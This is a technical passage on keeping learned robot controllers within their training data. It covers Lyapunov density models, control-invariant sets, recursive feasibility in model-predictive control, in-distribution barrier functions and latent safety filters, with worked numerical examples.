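Crosby and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated tasks with π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They changed the starting positions to make failures more common. Across 3,000 pairs of trials with identical starts, the system raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. It turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. Some of the new failures came from errors in the dynamics model, which sometimes predicted that the robot had grasped a wine bottle when it had not.

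Crosby and colleagues also tested LatentSafe, whose backup controller learns to remain in states from which the goal is still reachable, on four of the tasks. It reduced the average success rate from 65.2% to 59.2%, while their planner raised it to 80.9%. They conclude that a controller trained to stay inside a set of states gets little guidance on how to return after it has lost progress. However, they had adapted LatentSafe, which was designed for a different purpose, so its poor result is weaker evidence against this approach in general.

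The planner raised a real robot's success rate at opening a lunchbox from 40% to 60%. The monitor intervened in 34 of the 50 attempts, and 14 of those succeeded. All 16 attempts without an intervention succeeded, so the monitor missed no failures. It is unclear how many of the 20 failed attempts could still have succeeded when the monitor first intervened.

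## Why a limit met at every step can still fail later

The central objection to single-step density constraints is that a familiar step can lead to a state where no action is familiar. A controller in that state has to break its density limit, even though it met the limit at every earlier step. The objection applies most directly to planners that check the limit while they run, because they have no value function to account for later violations when they choose the current step.

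### Irrecoverable states and control-invariant sets

The same problem arises with physical safety. Suppose Kang's drone flies towards a tree at 10 metres per second and can't slow down. It has to move 2.5 metres sideways to miss the tree, and it can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared. This takes one second, so the drone must start turning at least 10 metres before the tree.

If the software checks for collisions every tenth of a second, the drone covers one metre between checks. At 9 metres from the tree, no action can prevent the crash, even though the space for the next several steps is clear. A check that covers only the next step passes until the drone is a metre away.

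In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a safety violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop. An engineer can usually list the violations in advance, but listing the irrecoverable states is harder because it requires knowing how the system moves.

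From every state in a control-invariant set, some endless sequence of actions keeps the system inside the set, so the set contains no irrecoverable states. For the drone, the set must account for speed and direction as well as position, since 9 metres from the tree is a safe distance for a drone already flying past it. If the permitted states form a control-invariant set, checking one step ahead is enough, because every permitted state has at least one action that leads to a permitted state.

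In the density version of the problem, a state-action pair violates the constraint if its estimated density is below the threshold c. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) object in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* that density models "have no notion of control invariance". A density model describes where the data lie but not how the system moves, so the controller may be unable to stay in the region above the threshold.

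A system with one dimension shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the state moves 10% further from zero at every step unless an action pushes it back:

s′ = 1.1s + a

The recorded states are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the recorded actions are mostly small, so the density threshold permits only actions between −0.5 and 0.5. Holding the system still at s takes an action of −0.1s, which the limit permits only if s is between −5 and 5. The control-invariant set is therefore half as wide as the range of recorded states. From s = 6, even the strongest permitted action toward zero, −0.5, moves the system to 6.1, then 6.21, and after 17 steps that all satisfy the limit, the system passes 10 and leaves the data.

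Kang and colleagues computed a two-dimensional example of this kind, in which the system spirals outwards when left alone. When the data consisted mostly of weak actions, the region where the controller could maintain a high density was very small.

A controller that takes an unfamiliar action has left the support of its data, but unlike one that has crashed, it may still act well and may later return to familiar states. How much harm follows depends on how accurate its model is outside the data.

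### Planning with a density limit

Model-predictive control seems to offer a simple answer, since the planner already looks several steps ahead. It can apply the density limit to every step of its plan. At each time step it chooses H actions to maximise

r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

subject to E(s_t, a_t) ≤ −log c for every t from 1 to H, where E is the estimated negative log-density and a dynamics model predicts the states.

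Kang and colleagues constructed an example showing that this does not stop a single-step limit from being short-sighted. The planner is given the exact dynamics and data distribution, so errors in either can't explain its failure.

The states and actions are whole numbers. The system starts at state 0, and an action a moves it from s to s + a and earns a reward of a, so the planner gets more reward by moving right. The construction works for any planning horizon H and any tolerance ε, the density below which a state-action pair counts as unfamiliar. With H = 3 and ε = 0.01, the dataset is as follows.

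| State | Recorded actions | Probability of each pair | Total for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| −2 | −1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | +1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | +1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0, +1, +2, … up to +12 | 1/104 | 1/8 |

These are the records of a game in which the player makes four moves. Half the time the player goes left, reaches −3 after three moves and stays there. The other half, the player goes right, reaches 3, makes one random move and stops. The random move has 13 equally likely values because 1/(8 × 13) = 1/104, or about 0.0096, which is just below the tolerance. (The commentary in the paper's appendix puts the erratic behaviour at −3, but the formulas put it at 3.)

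The strictest limit any plan can satisfy is c = 1/8. At state 0, two three-step plans meet it. Moving left three times earns −3 and moving right three times earns +3, so the planner chooses to move right. The plan ends when it reaches state 3, and the planner never checks whether a familiar action is available there.

After one move, the controller is at state 1 and plans again. Two more moves to the right would take it to state 3, where the third planned action would have a density of only 1/104. No three-step plan now satisfies the limit. The planner has detected the problem two steps before state 3, but the only recorded action at state 1 is another move to the right. If the controller keeps to recorded actions, it moves to state 2 and then state 3. It has then taken three steps at a density of 1/8 and has no action with a density above 0.01 for the fourth.

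The left-hand path has no such trap, because the controller can stay at −3 forever at a density of 1/8. A Lyapunov density model would permit only this path, because the model's value at the starting state reflects what happens later.

### How much the example proves

In their conference slides, Kang and colleagues say that a single-step constraint "can fail even in simple settings". The example supports that claim, but it involves a particular kind of trap.

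State 3 accounts for an eighth of the data, the same share as states 1 and 2, and only the actions taken there are dispersed. A limit on the density of states would therefore allow it. A support constraint with the 5% threshold from the earlier three-action example would also allow all 13 actions at state 3, since the behaviour policy takes each of them about 7.7% of the time.

The outcome is different under a bare support constraint, which permits every recorded action. At state 3, the best three-step plan is to stay twice and then move 12 to the right. The move has to come last because no state beyond 3 has any recorded actions. The controller carries out only the first action before planning again, and it makes the same plan each time, so it stays at 3 forever and never leaves the data.

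Dispersed actions also matter less when there is plenty of data. With 10,400 records, each pair on the way to state 3 appears 1,300 times and each pair at state 3 appears 100 times, which may be enough for an accurate prediction. A smaller tolerance leaves fewer examples of each final action. At ε = 0.0001, the construction spreads the last move over 1,250 actions, so the same number of records would contain about one example of each. Even then, a model that generalises well between similar actions could predict the results.

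The example defines failure only by density. The planner has a perfect model, so if it stepped back from state 1 to state 0, the move would work exactly as predicted. The limit forbids the move because the data contain no examples of it. With a learned model, the result would be uncertain.

Suppose instead that the recordings that move right end as soon as the player reaches state 3. The data then contain seven state-action pairs, each with probability 1/7, and none starts at state 3. A three-step planner would still choose to move right and would arrive at state 3, where no action was recorded. A support constraint also fails here, as does any other limit that checks only the three planned state-action pairs.

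### Longer horizons

A planner that looks one step further succeeds on the original dataset. From state 0, a four-step plan to the right must include an action at state 3, which breaks the limit. The planner moves left to −3 instead and stays there.

But the four-step planner fails on a different dataset. The player makes five moves, and each ordinary pair has a probability of 1/10. The trap lies at state 4, where ten actions have a probability of 1/100 each. Whatever the planner's horizon, the trap can lie just beyond it.

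This statement covers all possible datasets, but a designer has only one, and a long enough horizon may work for it. However, a longer horizon weakens the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar pairs if the tolerance stays the same, so keeping the contrast sharp also requires a smaller tolerance. With a horizon of 20 and a tolerance of 0.01, an ordinary pair has a density of 1/42 and a pair in the trap has a third of that.

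Thomas and colleagues start from the premise that short predictions often suffice. They assume there is a number H* such that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H* steps, whatever the controller does. For a car, H* is the time it takes to stop. A perfect planner that looks H* steps ahead can avoid irrecoverable states as well as violations.

The assumption also determines how large a penalty has to be when a value function does the looking ahead. Suppose a violation leaves the system in a permanent state that costs C at every step. The optimal policy avoids all unsafe actions if

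C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a cost of about 0.11 per step is enough if violations follow within 10 steps. If they can take 500 steps, the cost has to exceed 151. In their experiments with simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues used 10-step predictions.

Some systems have no such H*. In the one-dimensional example, a controller that starts at 5.01 and pushes back as hard as the limit permits takes 66 steps to leave the data, and this number grows without bound as the starting point approaches 5. A planner with a moderate horizon still comes close to the true edge of the control-invariant set, which is 5. It accepts states up to about 7.1 with 10 steps, about 5.8 with 20 and about 5.05 with 50. A planner whose reward increases as it moves outwards would become trapped in the remaining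 strip between 5 and its cutoff.

Long plans take more computation, and errors in the model build up over the steps. Kang and colleagues note that planners in model-based reinforcement learning often look as few as 10 or 20 steps ahead, about 1/150 of the whole task.

### What control theory asks of a plan

In control theory, the failure at state 1 is called a loss of recursive feasibility. A planner is recursively feasible if having one plan that satisfies the limits guarantees that it will have another at every later step. The planner in Kang and colleagues' example has a valid plan at state 0 but none at state 1.

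The standard remedy is to restrict where each plan may end. As *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains, the controller can build its next plan by dropping the action it has just taken, keeping the rest, and adding one new action at the end. If the old plan ended in a control-invariant set that satisfies the limits, there must be an action that makes the new plan end in that set too.

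This remedy works in the example without a longer horizon. Suppose each plan must end in a state where a familiar action keeps the system still. Three moves left lead to −3, where staying still has a density of 1/8. Three moves right lead to 3, where staying still has a density of 1/104. The planner has to go left, although this earns −3 instead of +3.

Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, describe control-invariant sets as extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to compute for nonlinear systems. A set of resting states is easier to find, but requiring every plan to end at rest can greatly reduce the number of states from which the controller can start. They also note that a sufficiently long horizon guarantees recursive feasibility, but that designers generally can't tell how long it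 must be, and that planning that far ahead may take too long to compute.

The method Lunardi and colleagues propose doesn't need a control-invariant set. It lets the system leave the set as long as it can return within the planning horizon without violating any limit. Once a plan reaches the set at some time step, later plans must also be in the set at that step, until a new visit replaces it. The guarantee assumes an accurate model and no disturbances. Computing such a set exactly is as hard as computing a control-invariant one, but Lunardi and colleagues expect an approximate set to meet the weaker condition more often.

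For some systems, a long enough horizon can replace a restriction on where plans end. *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* considers linear systems with convex limits and a quadratic penalty for straying from a target. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can satisfy its limits forever. Any closed and bounded region strictly inside the kernel is safe to start from if the horizon is long enough. The one-dimensional example is consistent with this result, since the horizon it needs grows without bound near the edge at 5.

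In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) extend each plan and give the cost of the extension a large weight. They prove that if the planner can steer a state close to the target within its horizon, a large enough weight makes that state a safe starting point.

These theorems are about controllers whose cost functions steer them towards a resting point. In Kang and colleagues' example, the reward steers the planner towards the trap, so the theorems give no reason to expect the planner to turn back before it is caught.

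### A guarantee that ends with the plan

Kang and colleagues also prove a general bound for planning with a density limit, now allowing for errors in the density estimate and the dynamics model. From any state where the planner finds a valid plan, there is a sequence of actions for which

log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ log c − ε_p − (L_P × ε_f × e^ε_p/c) × (1 + L_f + … + L_f^(t−1))

for every step t up to the horizon H. For later steps the right-hand side is −∞, which means that the bound gives no guarantee at all.

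The estimated log-density is wrong by at most ε_p. The model's prediction of the next state is wrong by at most ε_f/P(s, a), so larger errors are possible where data are scarce. The difference between two states can grow by a factor of at most L_f in one step. L_P limits how quickly the estimated log-density changes between points.

The guarantee weakens even before the plan ends. With a threshold of c = 0.01, a perfect density estimate, L_P = 1, ε_f = 0.0001 and L_f = 1.2, the guaranteed density is about 77% of the threshold at step 10 and about 15% at step 20. A longer plan extends the guarantee to more steps, but the guarantee may be too weak at those steps to be useful.

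There is no guarantee after step H, so the density can fall then, as the integer example shows, but it doesn't have to. The bound guarantees that a suitable sequence of actions exists, but a controller that replans at every step may neither follow that sequence nor find another valid plan later.

### When a single-step limit is enough

If every familiar state-action pair leads to a state with at least one familiar action, the controller can keep meeting a single-step limit indefinitely, whichever familiar actions it chooses. In Kang and colleagues' terms, the set of familiar pairs is itself control-invariant. If outcomes are random, the condition must hold for every possible outcome.

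Fujimoto and colleagues' proof for finite, deterministic problems relies on a version of this condition in which a pair counts as familiar if it appears in the dataset at least once. They call a dataset that meets this version coherent.

Data collected as whole trajectories are coherent only if the trajectories run to a real end. The recordings in the integer example stop after four moves because the player stops, so states 4 to 15 appear only as destinations. Time limits on real recordings can leave the same gap. A coherent dataset can also fail the condition if the designer sets the threshold above one record, because a state can appear in the data without any action that meets the threshold.

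Data from a controller that stabilises the system come closer to meeting the condition. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the recorded actions had been around −0.2s instead of around zero, with the threshold again permitting a deviation of 0.5 either way. The next state is then 0.9s plus or minus 0.5, so a system at the edge of the data, s = 10, moves to 9.5 at most. Every permitted action keeps the system within the familiar region, so there is no benefit to looking further ahead.

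Kang and colleagues found much the same in their two-dimensional system. When the data came from a noisy stabilising controller, the region where a controller could maintain a high density covered most of the original high-density region's volume.

Data collectors can also help by leaving out states where failure has not happened yet but is inevitable. Castañeda and colleagues assume that their demonstrations contain no such states, and for a simulated car they drove the routes by hand to make sure of this. If a dataset includes the final seconds before each crash, an ordinary density model would assign high density to the states in those seconds.

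A designer can partly test the condition on recorded sequences by checking whether each familiar step is followed by another familiar step. If it is, the state between them has at least one familiar action. If it isn't, the step needs a closer look, because a different action in that state might still be familiar. The test doesn't cover unrecorded steps that the density model also rates as familiar.

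In the integer example at a threshold of 1/8, only the step from 2 to 3 fails. Removing that step leaves state 2 without a permitted action, so the step from 1 to 2 must also be removed. The step from 0 to 1 must then be removed for the same reason, which leaves only the path to the left.

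## Limits that account for every future step

The integer example has few recorded moves and a single threshold, so its dead ends were easy to remove by hand. A Lyapunov density model removes them for every threshold at once. For each state and action, it gives the highest density level the system can stay above from then on, so a controller can judge a step by looking up one number. Kang and colleagues derived it from the control Lyapunov function, an older tool from control theory, by replacing the target state with a data distribution.

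### Control Lyapunov functions

An equilibrium is a state in which some action keeps the system still. A control Lyapunov function W gives every state a number, which engineers often compare to energy. W is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit far away. It also meets one further condition:

for every state s, some action leads to a next state s′ with W(s′) ≤ W(s)

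A controller can therefore always avoid raising the energy. If the system starts at an energy of 3, the controller can keep it at or below 3 forever, so the states with W ≤ 3 form a control-invariant set. The same is true of every other level, and a low enough level keeps the system as close to the equilibrium as the designer wants.

In the one-dimensional system s′ = 1.1s + a, the distance from zero is a control Lyapunov function if the controller can use any action, because a = −0.1s keeps the state unchanged. If actions must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the distance no longer meets the condition for states more than 5 from zero, because every permitted action there increases it.

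Such a function contains no information about the data, so it would give a good value to a state near the equilibrium even if no recording included anything close to that state.

### Two conditions that tie stability to data

A Lyapunov density model G gives a number to every state-action pair. With E(s, a) again standing for the negative log-density, G must meet two conditions:

1. After any pair (s, a), some next action a′ has G(s′, a′) ≤ G(s, a).
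2. G(s, a) ≥ E(s, a) for every pair.

Suppose the controller takes a step with G ≤ −log c, where c is the density threshold. By the second condition, the step has a density of at least c. By the first condition, the next state has an action whose G is no higher, so the controller can meet the threshold again at that step and, by the same argument, at every later one. The state-action pairs with G ≤ −log c therefore form a control-invariant set.

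The set consists of state-action pairs because familiar actions in the same familiar state can be good or bad. In the one-dimensional system, doing nothing at s = 4.9 is familiar, but it moves the system to 5.39, and no permitted action can bring it back from there. Only actions between −0.5 and −0.39 keep it within 5.

Many functions meet the two conditions, including some useless ones. If no pair has a density below 0.001, a constant G of 6.9 qualifies, but it permits every action at thresholds up to 0.001 and none at stricter ones. Kang and colleagues therefore look for the maximal Lyapunov density model, which permits the largest possible set at every threshold. It has a closed form:

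G(s₀, a₀) = the minimum over future actions a₁, a₂, … of the maximum over t ≥ 0 of E(s_t, a_t)

For each possible future, the maximum picks out the rarest pair the system would meet. The minimum then selects the future whose rarest pair is least rare. If G is 4.6, the highest density the system can stay at or above forever is about 0.01.

The maximal model gives the largest control-invariant set at a given threshold. If it leaves out a state-action pair, no sequence of later actions can keep the density above the threshold, so no control-invariant set at that threshold can include the pair. The planner can therefore use every pair that is compatible with the guarantee.

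The same function works for every threshold. In the one-dimensional system, if large actions are rarer than small ones, a threshold that permits actions up to 0.5 allows states from −5 to 5, and a stricter threshold that permits actions up to 0.2 allows states from −2 to 2.

The familiar region need not surround a resting point. Kang and colleagues also used ring-shaped data for their spiralling system. From one starting point, the controller that minimises G kept circling within the ring indefinitely. From another that the density model also rated as in-distribution, the same controller could not avoid leaving the data.

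### The backup and the trapped planner

An algorithm can compute the maximal model with a backup that resembles the one in Q-learning:

G(s, a) ← max{E(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′)}

The iteration starts with G equal to E. After k backups, G accounts for the current step and the next k steps. Each backup raises a value or leaves it unchanged, and the values converge to the closed form wherever the closed form is finite.

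In the integer example, most recorded pairs have a probability of 1/8, so their E is ln 8, or 2.08. The dispersed actions at state 3 have a probability of 1/104, so their E is ln 104, or 4.64. Each backup carries this higher value one step closer to the starting state.

| Move | Start | After 1 backup | After 2 backups | After 3 backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | 2.08 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
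| From 1 to 2 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| From 0 to 1 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 4.64 |
| From 0 to −1 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

With a threshold of 1/8, the limit on G is 2.08. After three backups, this limit excludes the move to the right, so the planner has to go left.

A planner that looks only one step ahead would make the same choice, because G already contains the relevant facts about later steps. G also gives the planner recursive feasibility. If the first step of a plan satisfies the limit, the first condition provides a next action that also satisfies it, and the same is true at every later step, so the planner can always find a new plan of any length.

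The threshold still matters. If it is 0.009, just below 1/104, the limit on G is 4.71 and the planner may go right. At state 3 it may then only stay where it is, because every other recorded action leads to a state with no recorded actions.

A value function discounts a penalty more the further in the future it falls, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. The backup for G takes a maximum instead of a discounted sum, so the rarest unavoidable state-action pair counts in full however many steps away it is. G also doesn't depend on rewards, so a designer can use one Lyapunov density model for many tasks on the same system, whereas a value function with a built-in penalty serves only the task it was trained for.

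### Learning the model from recordings

Kang and colleagues computed G for the spiralling system, which has two state dimensions and one action dimension, on a grid of about four million points. This took roughly a minute on a laptop. Their simulated hopping robot has 12 state and three action dimensions, so a grid with 100 points in each dimension would need 10³⁰ points. For the robot, they instead used neural networks and learned from recorded transitions, without knowing the dynamics.

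A normalising flow first learns the density of the recorded pairs, which gives E. In two of the tasks, the hopper and a lunar lander, the flow's estimates were then overridden at points where an episode had ended early, so that those points were labelled as much rarer than anything else in the data. G therefore reflects some information about failure as well as density in these two tasks.

Actor-critic training comes next. The critic is the network for G, and it learns to match the backup on recorded transitions:

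target = max{E(s, a), γ × G(s′, π(s′))}

The actor π learns to choose the action with the lowest G, because searching all continuous actions for the exact minimum would take too long. Apart from the backup, training closely follows standard offline reinforcement learning.

Searching for a minimum leads to model exploitation again, this time through underestimates instead of overestimates. Training favours actions whose estimated G is too low, and these errors make unfamiliar actions look sustainable. To counter this, the algorithm trains two networks for G and uses the higher of their estimates in the target. It also adds a conservative term, adapted from the offline method conservative Q-learning, which raises the estimated G for random actions and for actions the policy proposes.

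At run time, the controller samples many random action sequences and uses a learned dynamics model to predict where each would lead. It discards every sequence in which any step has G above −log c, then takes the first action of the remaining sequence with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it takes the actor's action, which should have the lowest G available.

### What the discount hides

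With a discount of γ = 1, the backup matches the closed form. A smaller discount helps with the theory, but it changes the quantity that the algorithm computes to

the minimum over future actions of the maximum over t of γ^t × E(s_t, a_t)

Kang and colleagues describe this as making distant densities count as lower than they are. But for probabilities below 1, E is positive, so shrinking it makes a distant pair's density count as higher. A trap like the one at state 3 no longer raises G above ln 8 if it is at least 80 steps away at γ = 0.99, or at least eight steps away at γ = 0.9. G will rise above ln 8 as the controller gets closer, but by then it may be too late to avoid the trap.

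For continuous quantities, where densities can exceed 1, the effect of discounting depends on the units. Measuring a speed in different units adds a constant to E everywhere. This doesn't affect an undiscounted comparison between two futures, but it can change the result of a discounted one. Kang and colleagues used γ = 1 for the hopper and the lunar lander and 0.9 for a blood-glucose task.

### How errors in learning spread

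A learned G has errors, and the backup passes them on. To bound the result, Kang and colleagues define the recoverability R of a system as the largest factor by which density can rise along any path from a recorded pair. If the system can get from a pair with a density of 0.001 to one with a density of 0.1, R is at least 100. Let ε be the largest average error that any round of training makes in fitting the backup. After K rounds,

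average error in G ≤ R × ε/(1 − γ) + γ^K × (the largest initial error)

The averages weight each pair by its probability in the data. The second term goes to zero as training continues. With R = 10, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 1, which corresponds to misjudging a density by a factor of about 2.7.

The definition of R doesn't seem to fit the proof. Errors matter most when common pairs lead to rare ones, because training has few examples of the rare pairs and the backup carries their errors back to the common pairs. Bounding these errors requires a limit on how far density can fall along a path, but R limits how far it can rise.

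A case with no choices shows the difference. Suppose a pair with a probability of 99% always leads to one with a probability of 1%, which then repeats forever. Density never rises, so R = 1. If training underestimates G by 1 at the rare pair and is otherwise exact, the average fitting error is 0.01, and the bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.1. But the error at the rare pair causes an error of 0.9 at the common pair, so the true average error is about 0.9. Small fitting errors can still grow when the system moves between common and rare pairs, but the bound needs a different constant.

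The guarantee for control builds on this result. Suppose the controller takes an action whose learned G is at most −log c. Then for every later step t, some sequence of actions satisfies

log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ γ^(−t) × [log c − R × ε × e^ε_p/(c(1 − γ))] − ε_p

where ε_p is the largest error in the estimated log-density. The fraction contains 1/c because ε is an average. A pair with a probability of 0.01 could account for the whole average error, in which case its own error would be 100 times as large. Low thresholds therefore admit pairs where G may be badly wrong.

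The factor γ^(−t) grows with time, so the guarantee weakens at later steps. Even with no errors, a threshold of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 guarantees a density of only about 0.0005 at step 50 and 0.000003 at step 100.

Kang and colleagues also give a version for γ = 1, in which the guarantee does not weaken over time. It replaces 1/(1 − γ) with a number of steps, K_fin, and assumes that after K_fin steps the system always reaches states where G and E nearly agree. They expect stable systems to behave this way. This guarantee outlasts the corresponding one for a planner with a single-step density limit, which holds only until the end of the plan, but it depends on a property of the system that the designer may not be able to check.

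For the trapped planner, the analysis guarantees success if the density estimate is perfect and the threshold is at least R × (H + 2) × ε plus the tolerance, where ε is the average fitting error. With H = 3, R = 13, a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 1/8, ε has to be below about 0.0018. In practice, the planner can succeed with much larger errors. The two moves have values of 2.08 and 4.64, so with a threshold of about 0.035, halfway between them on the log scale, the planner still chooses correctly if neither learned value is wrong by more than 1.28.

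### Random outcomes and unfamiliar inputs

The definition assumes deterministic dynamics, in which an action in a given state always has the same result. If outcomes are random, a sequence of actions does not determine the densities the system will meet, and training on sampled transitions would average G over the outcomes. Suppose a familiar action leads to a state with a G of 2.08 99% of the time and a state with a G of 10 the other 1%. The average is about 2.16, which passes a density threshold of 0.1, even though one outcome in a hundred leads to a density of about 0.00005.

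Incomplete observations cause a similar problem, because situations that look alike can develop differently. Kang and colleagues extend their analysis to this case by adding an error term that depends on how much the next observation varies. The resulting guarantee applies to the average next observation, so an unusual outcome can still lead the controller into situations the data doesn't cover.

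The learned limit can also suffer from the distribution shift it is meant to prevent. Training compares G with its target only on recorded pairs, but the planner evaluates G on many others and picks the most rewarding one that satisfies the limit. It can therefore pick a pair whose learned G is wrongly low. A simple partial fix included in the analysis is to replace the learned G with the higher of G and E. The true G is never below E, so this replacement never increases the error. It also makes the learned limit at least as strict as the single-step density limit at the same threshold, though both still depend on the density estimate.

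### In-distribution barrier functions

A control barrier function B also marks out a control-invariant set, but it does so with a single boundary. B is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside, and at every state some action must satisfy

rate of change of B ≥ −αB

for a positive constant α. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of B on the right.) With α = 1, B may fall by up to 2 per second where B = 2, but by only 0.1 per second where B = 0.1. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a controller that obeys the condition slows its approach and never crosses.

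Engineers use such functions to filter the actions of an existing controller. At each moment, the filter finds the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the controller's output. If the action's effect on the motion is linear, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve about a thousand times a second.

The hard part is finding B. Castañeda and colleagues train a neural network to act as an approximate barrier function around a set of safe demonstrations, using three goals:

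- B should be positive in demonstrated states.
- B should be negative in states outside the demonstrations.
- The recorded actions should satisfy the limit on how fast B may fall.

Using every recorded action for the third goal, and not just the actions of one policy, makes the filter less restrictive.

The demonstrations contain no examples for the second goal, so the algorithm generates them. It trains a behavioural-cloning model, draws random actions in each demonstrated state, and keeps those that are unlikely under the model. A dynamics model then predicts the state each action would lead to after one time step, and the algorithm labels these predicted states as unsafe.

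This keeps the artificial unsafe states close to the demonstrations, which helps the network learn a precise boundary. But an unlikely action may not lead to an unfamiliar state. In one of the paper's simulations, a time step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a robot in the middle of an area that the demonstrations cover well will usually still be there one step later. The first two goals then push the value of B in opposite directions at nearly the same state.

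The method works from camera images. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short code, and the algorithm learns the dynamics and the barrier function for these codes. Kang and colleagues did not test their method on images.

Castañeda and colleagues state that their training does not guarantee that any set is control invariant. It encourages the barrier conditions only at individual training points, so the conditions could fail anywhere between them. The method also has no backup to propagate later problems to earlier states. It relies on the demonstrations containing no doomed states and on the condition holding all along the boundary. A Lyapunov density model accounts for steps further ahead when its learning succeeds. The designer can also change its threshold without retraining, while a barrier function has a single boundary fixed during training.

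### Latent safety filters

Some failures, such as spilling a drink, are hard to describe with a formula but easy to recognise in an image. Latent safety filters, which Kensuke Nakamura and colleagues introduced in 2025, learn to avoid such failures using a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a code z and predicts how actions change z. A classifier trained on labelled examples outputs a margin ℓ(z), which is negative when z represents a failure.

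Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the backup as

V(z) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

When γ is close to 1, V is the lowest safety margin that the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible. The backup for V is the backup for G with the signs reversed, because computing V means maximizing the lowest future margin, whereas computing G means minimizing the highest future rarity. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis uses calculations of this type to find the states from which a system can't avoid failure.

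At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to. If V at that state is above a small margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained to maximise V takes over.

The discount also makes this filter give too little weight to distant failures. Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure t steps away and −1 from then on. The backup then gives V = 1 − 2γ^t. At γ = 0.99, V is positive if the failure is 69 or more steps away, so the filter would accept a state from which failure is unavoidable.

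A more basic problem is that V comes from imagined futures. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that must keep out of two regions. For one of these regions, the training data contain no examples of the car entering. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives into that region, the predicted car jumps to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter classifies the action as safe.

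Checking whether the predicted state is familiar wouldn't help, because the imagined car ends up in a familiar state. Any planner that tests the density of states predicted by a learned model has the same problem. Seo and colleagues therefore measure the model's uncertainty about the transition from z under action a, which can be high even when the predicted state is familiar.

They train several networks to predict the next code, each as a bell curve, and calculate

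u = (entropy of the combined prediction) − (average entropy of the individual predictions)

where entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If the networks all predict the same wide curve, the outcome is random but the networks agree, and u is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, u is high, which suggests that they lack data.

The filter then treats high uncertainty as a failure by replacing the margin ℓ(z) with the lower of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. The rest of the reachability analysis stays the same, so the filter learns to avoid states that would inevitably lead to high uncertainty.

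MOReL also trains its policy to avoid state-action pairs on which its models disagree, but it balances that risk against reward. The reachability filter doesn't use reward, and a designer can apply it to the actions of any policy or even a human operator.

### Setting the uncertainty threshold

Seo and colleagues choose ε by conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from held-out data. For each held-out trajectory, they find the value that u stays below on all but a small share of steps. They then sort these values from smallest to largest. With 99 trajectories and a tolerated error of 5%, ε is the 95th value. If the share of steps allowed above each trajectory's value is also 5%, a new trajectory from the same source has at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed ε.

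This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the held-out data contain no unfamiliar transitions. The guarantee also covers only new trajectories from the same distribution as the held-out ones. A robot running a new policy, with a filter overriding some of its actions, produces trajectories from a different distribution.

Seo and colleagues say that their guarantee covers this detection step but not the whole filter, which also depends on an approximate V. They assume the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances. They add that a world model can be wrong even about familiar transitions, and that their backup considers average outcomes instead of the worst ones. Their method also needs labelled failures to recognise known kinds of failure, while a Lyapunov density model can work from density alone.

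### Learned filters in 2026

A proof about an exact function doesn't automatically apply to a network that approximates it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, makes this point about learned barrier functions. The network has the guarantee only if someone separately verifies that it meets the proof's conditions, and the experiments on one prominent method did not include that step. The same reasoning applies to a learned G.

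Wan and colleagues group latent safety filters with other checks based on signals from the robot's own models. They consider these checks the easiest to obtain but only indirectly related to how well the robot does its task, since a model can give a good score to a failure it doesn't detect.

Several research groups have extended latent safety filters. One extension lets the operator change the unsafe region while the robot runs. Another replaces the reachability value with a learned barrier function, so that the filter corrects actions smoothly instead of switching abruptly to the fallback. A third gives conditions under which a barrier function learned on compressed codes keeps its guarantee on the real system. The survey, whose literature search ended in July 2026, discusses neither Lyapunov density models nor in-distribution barrier functions. This suggests work on robot policies has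 moved towards filters based on world models, although a survey this broad will leave out many methods.

The survey also sets a demanding standard for any check that decides whether an action may go ahead. A planner that picks the most rewarding permitted action searches for the check's mistakes, so one small region of wrong scores can defeat the check, even if its average accuracy is good enough for ranking recorded behaviour, which did not come from such a search. Wan and colleagues propose deliberately searching for inputs that each check wrongly accepts, and report that nobody in robotics has yet done this for a learned check.

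## Limits on visited states and whole trajectories

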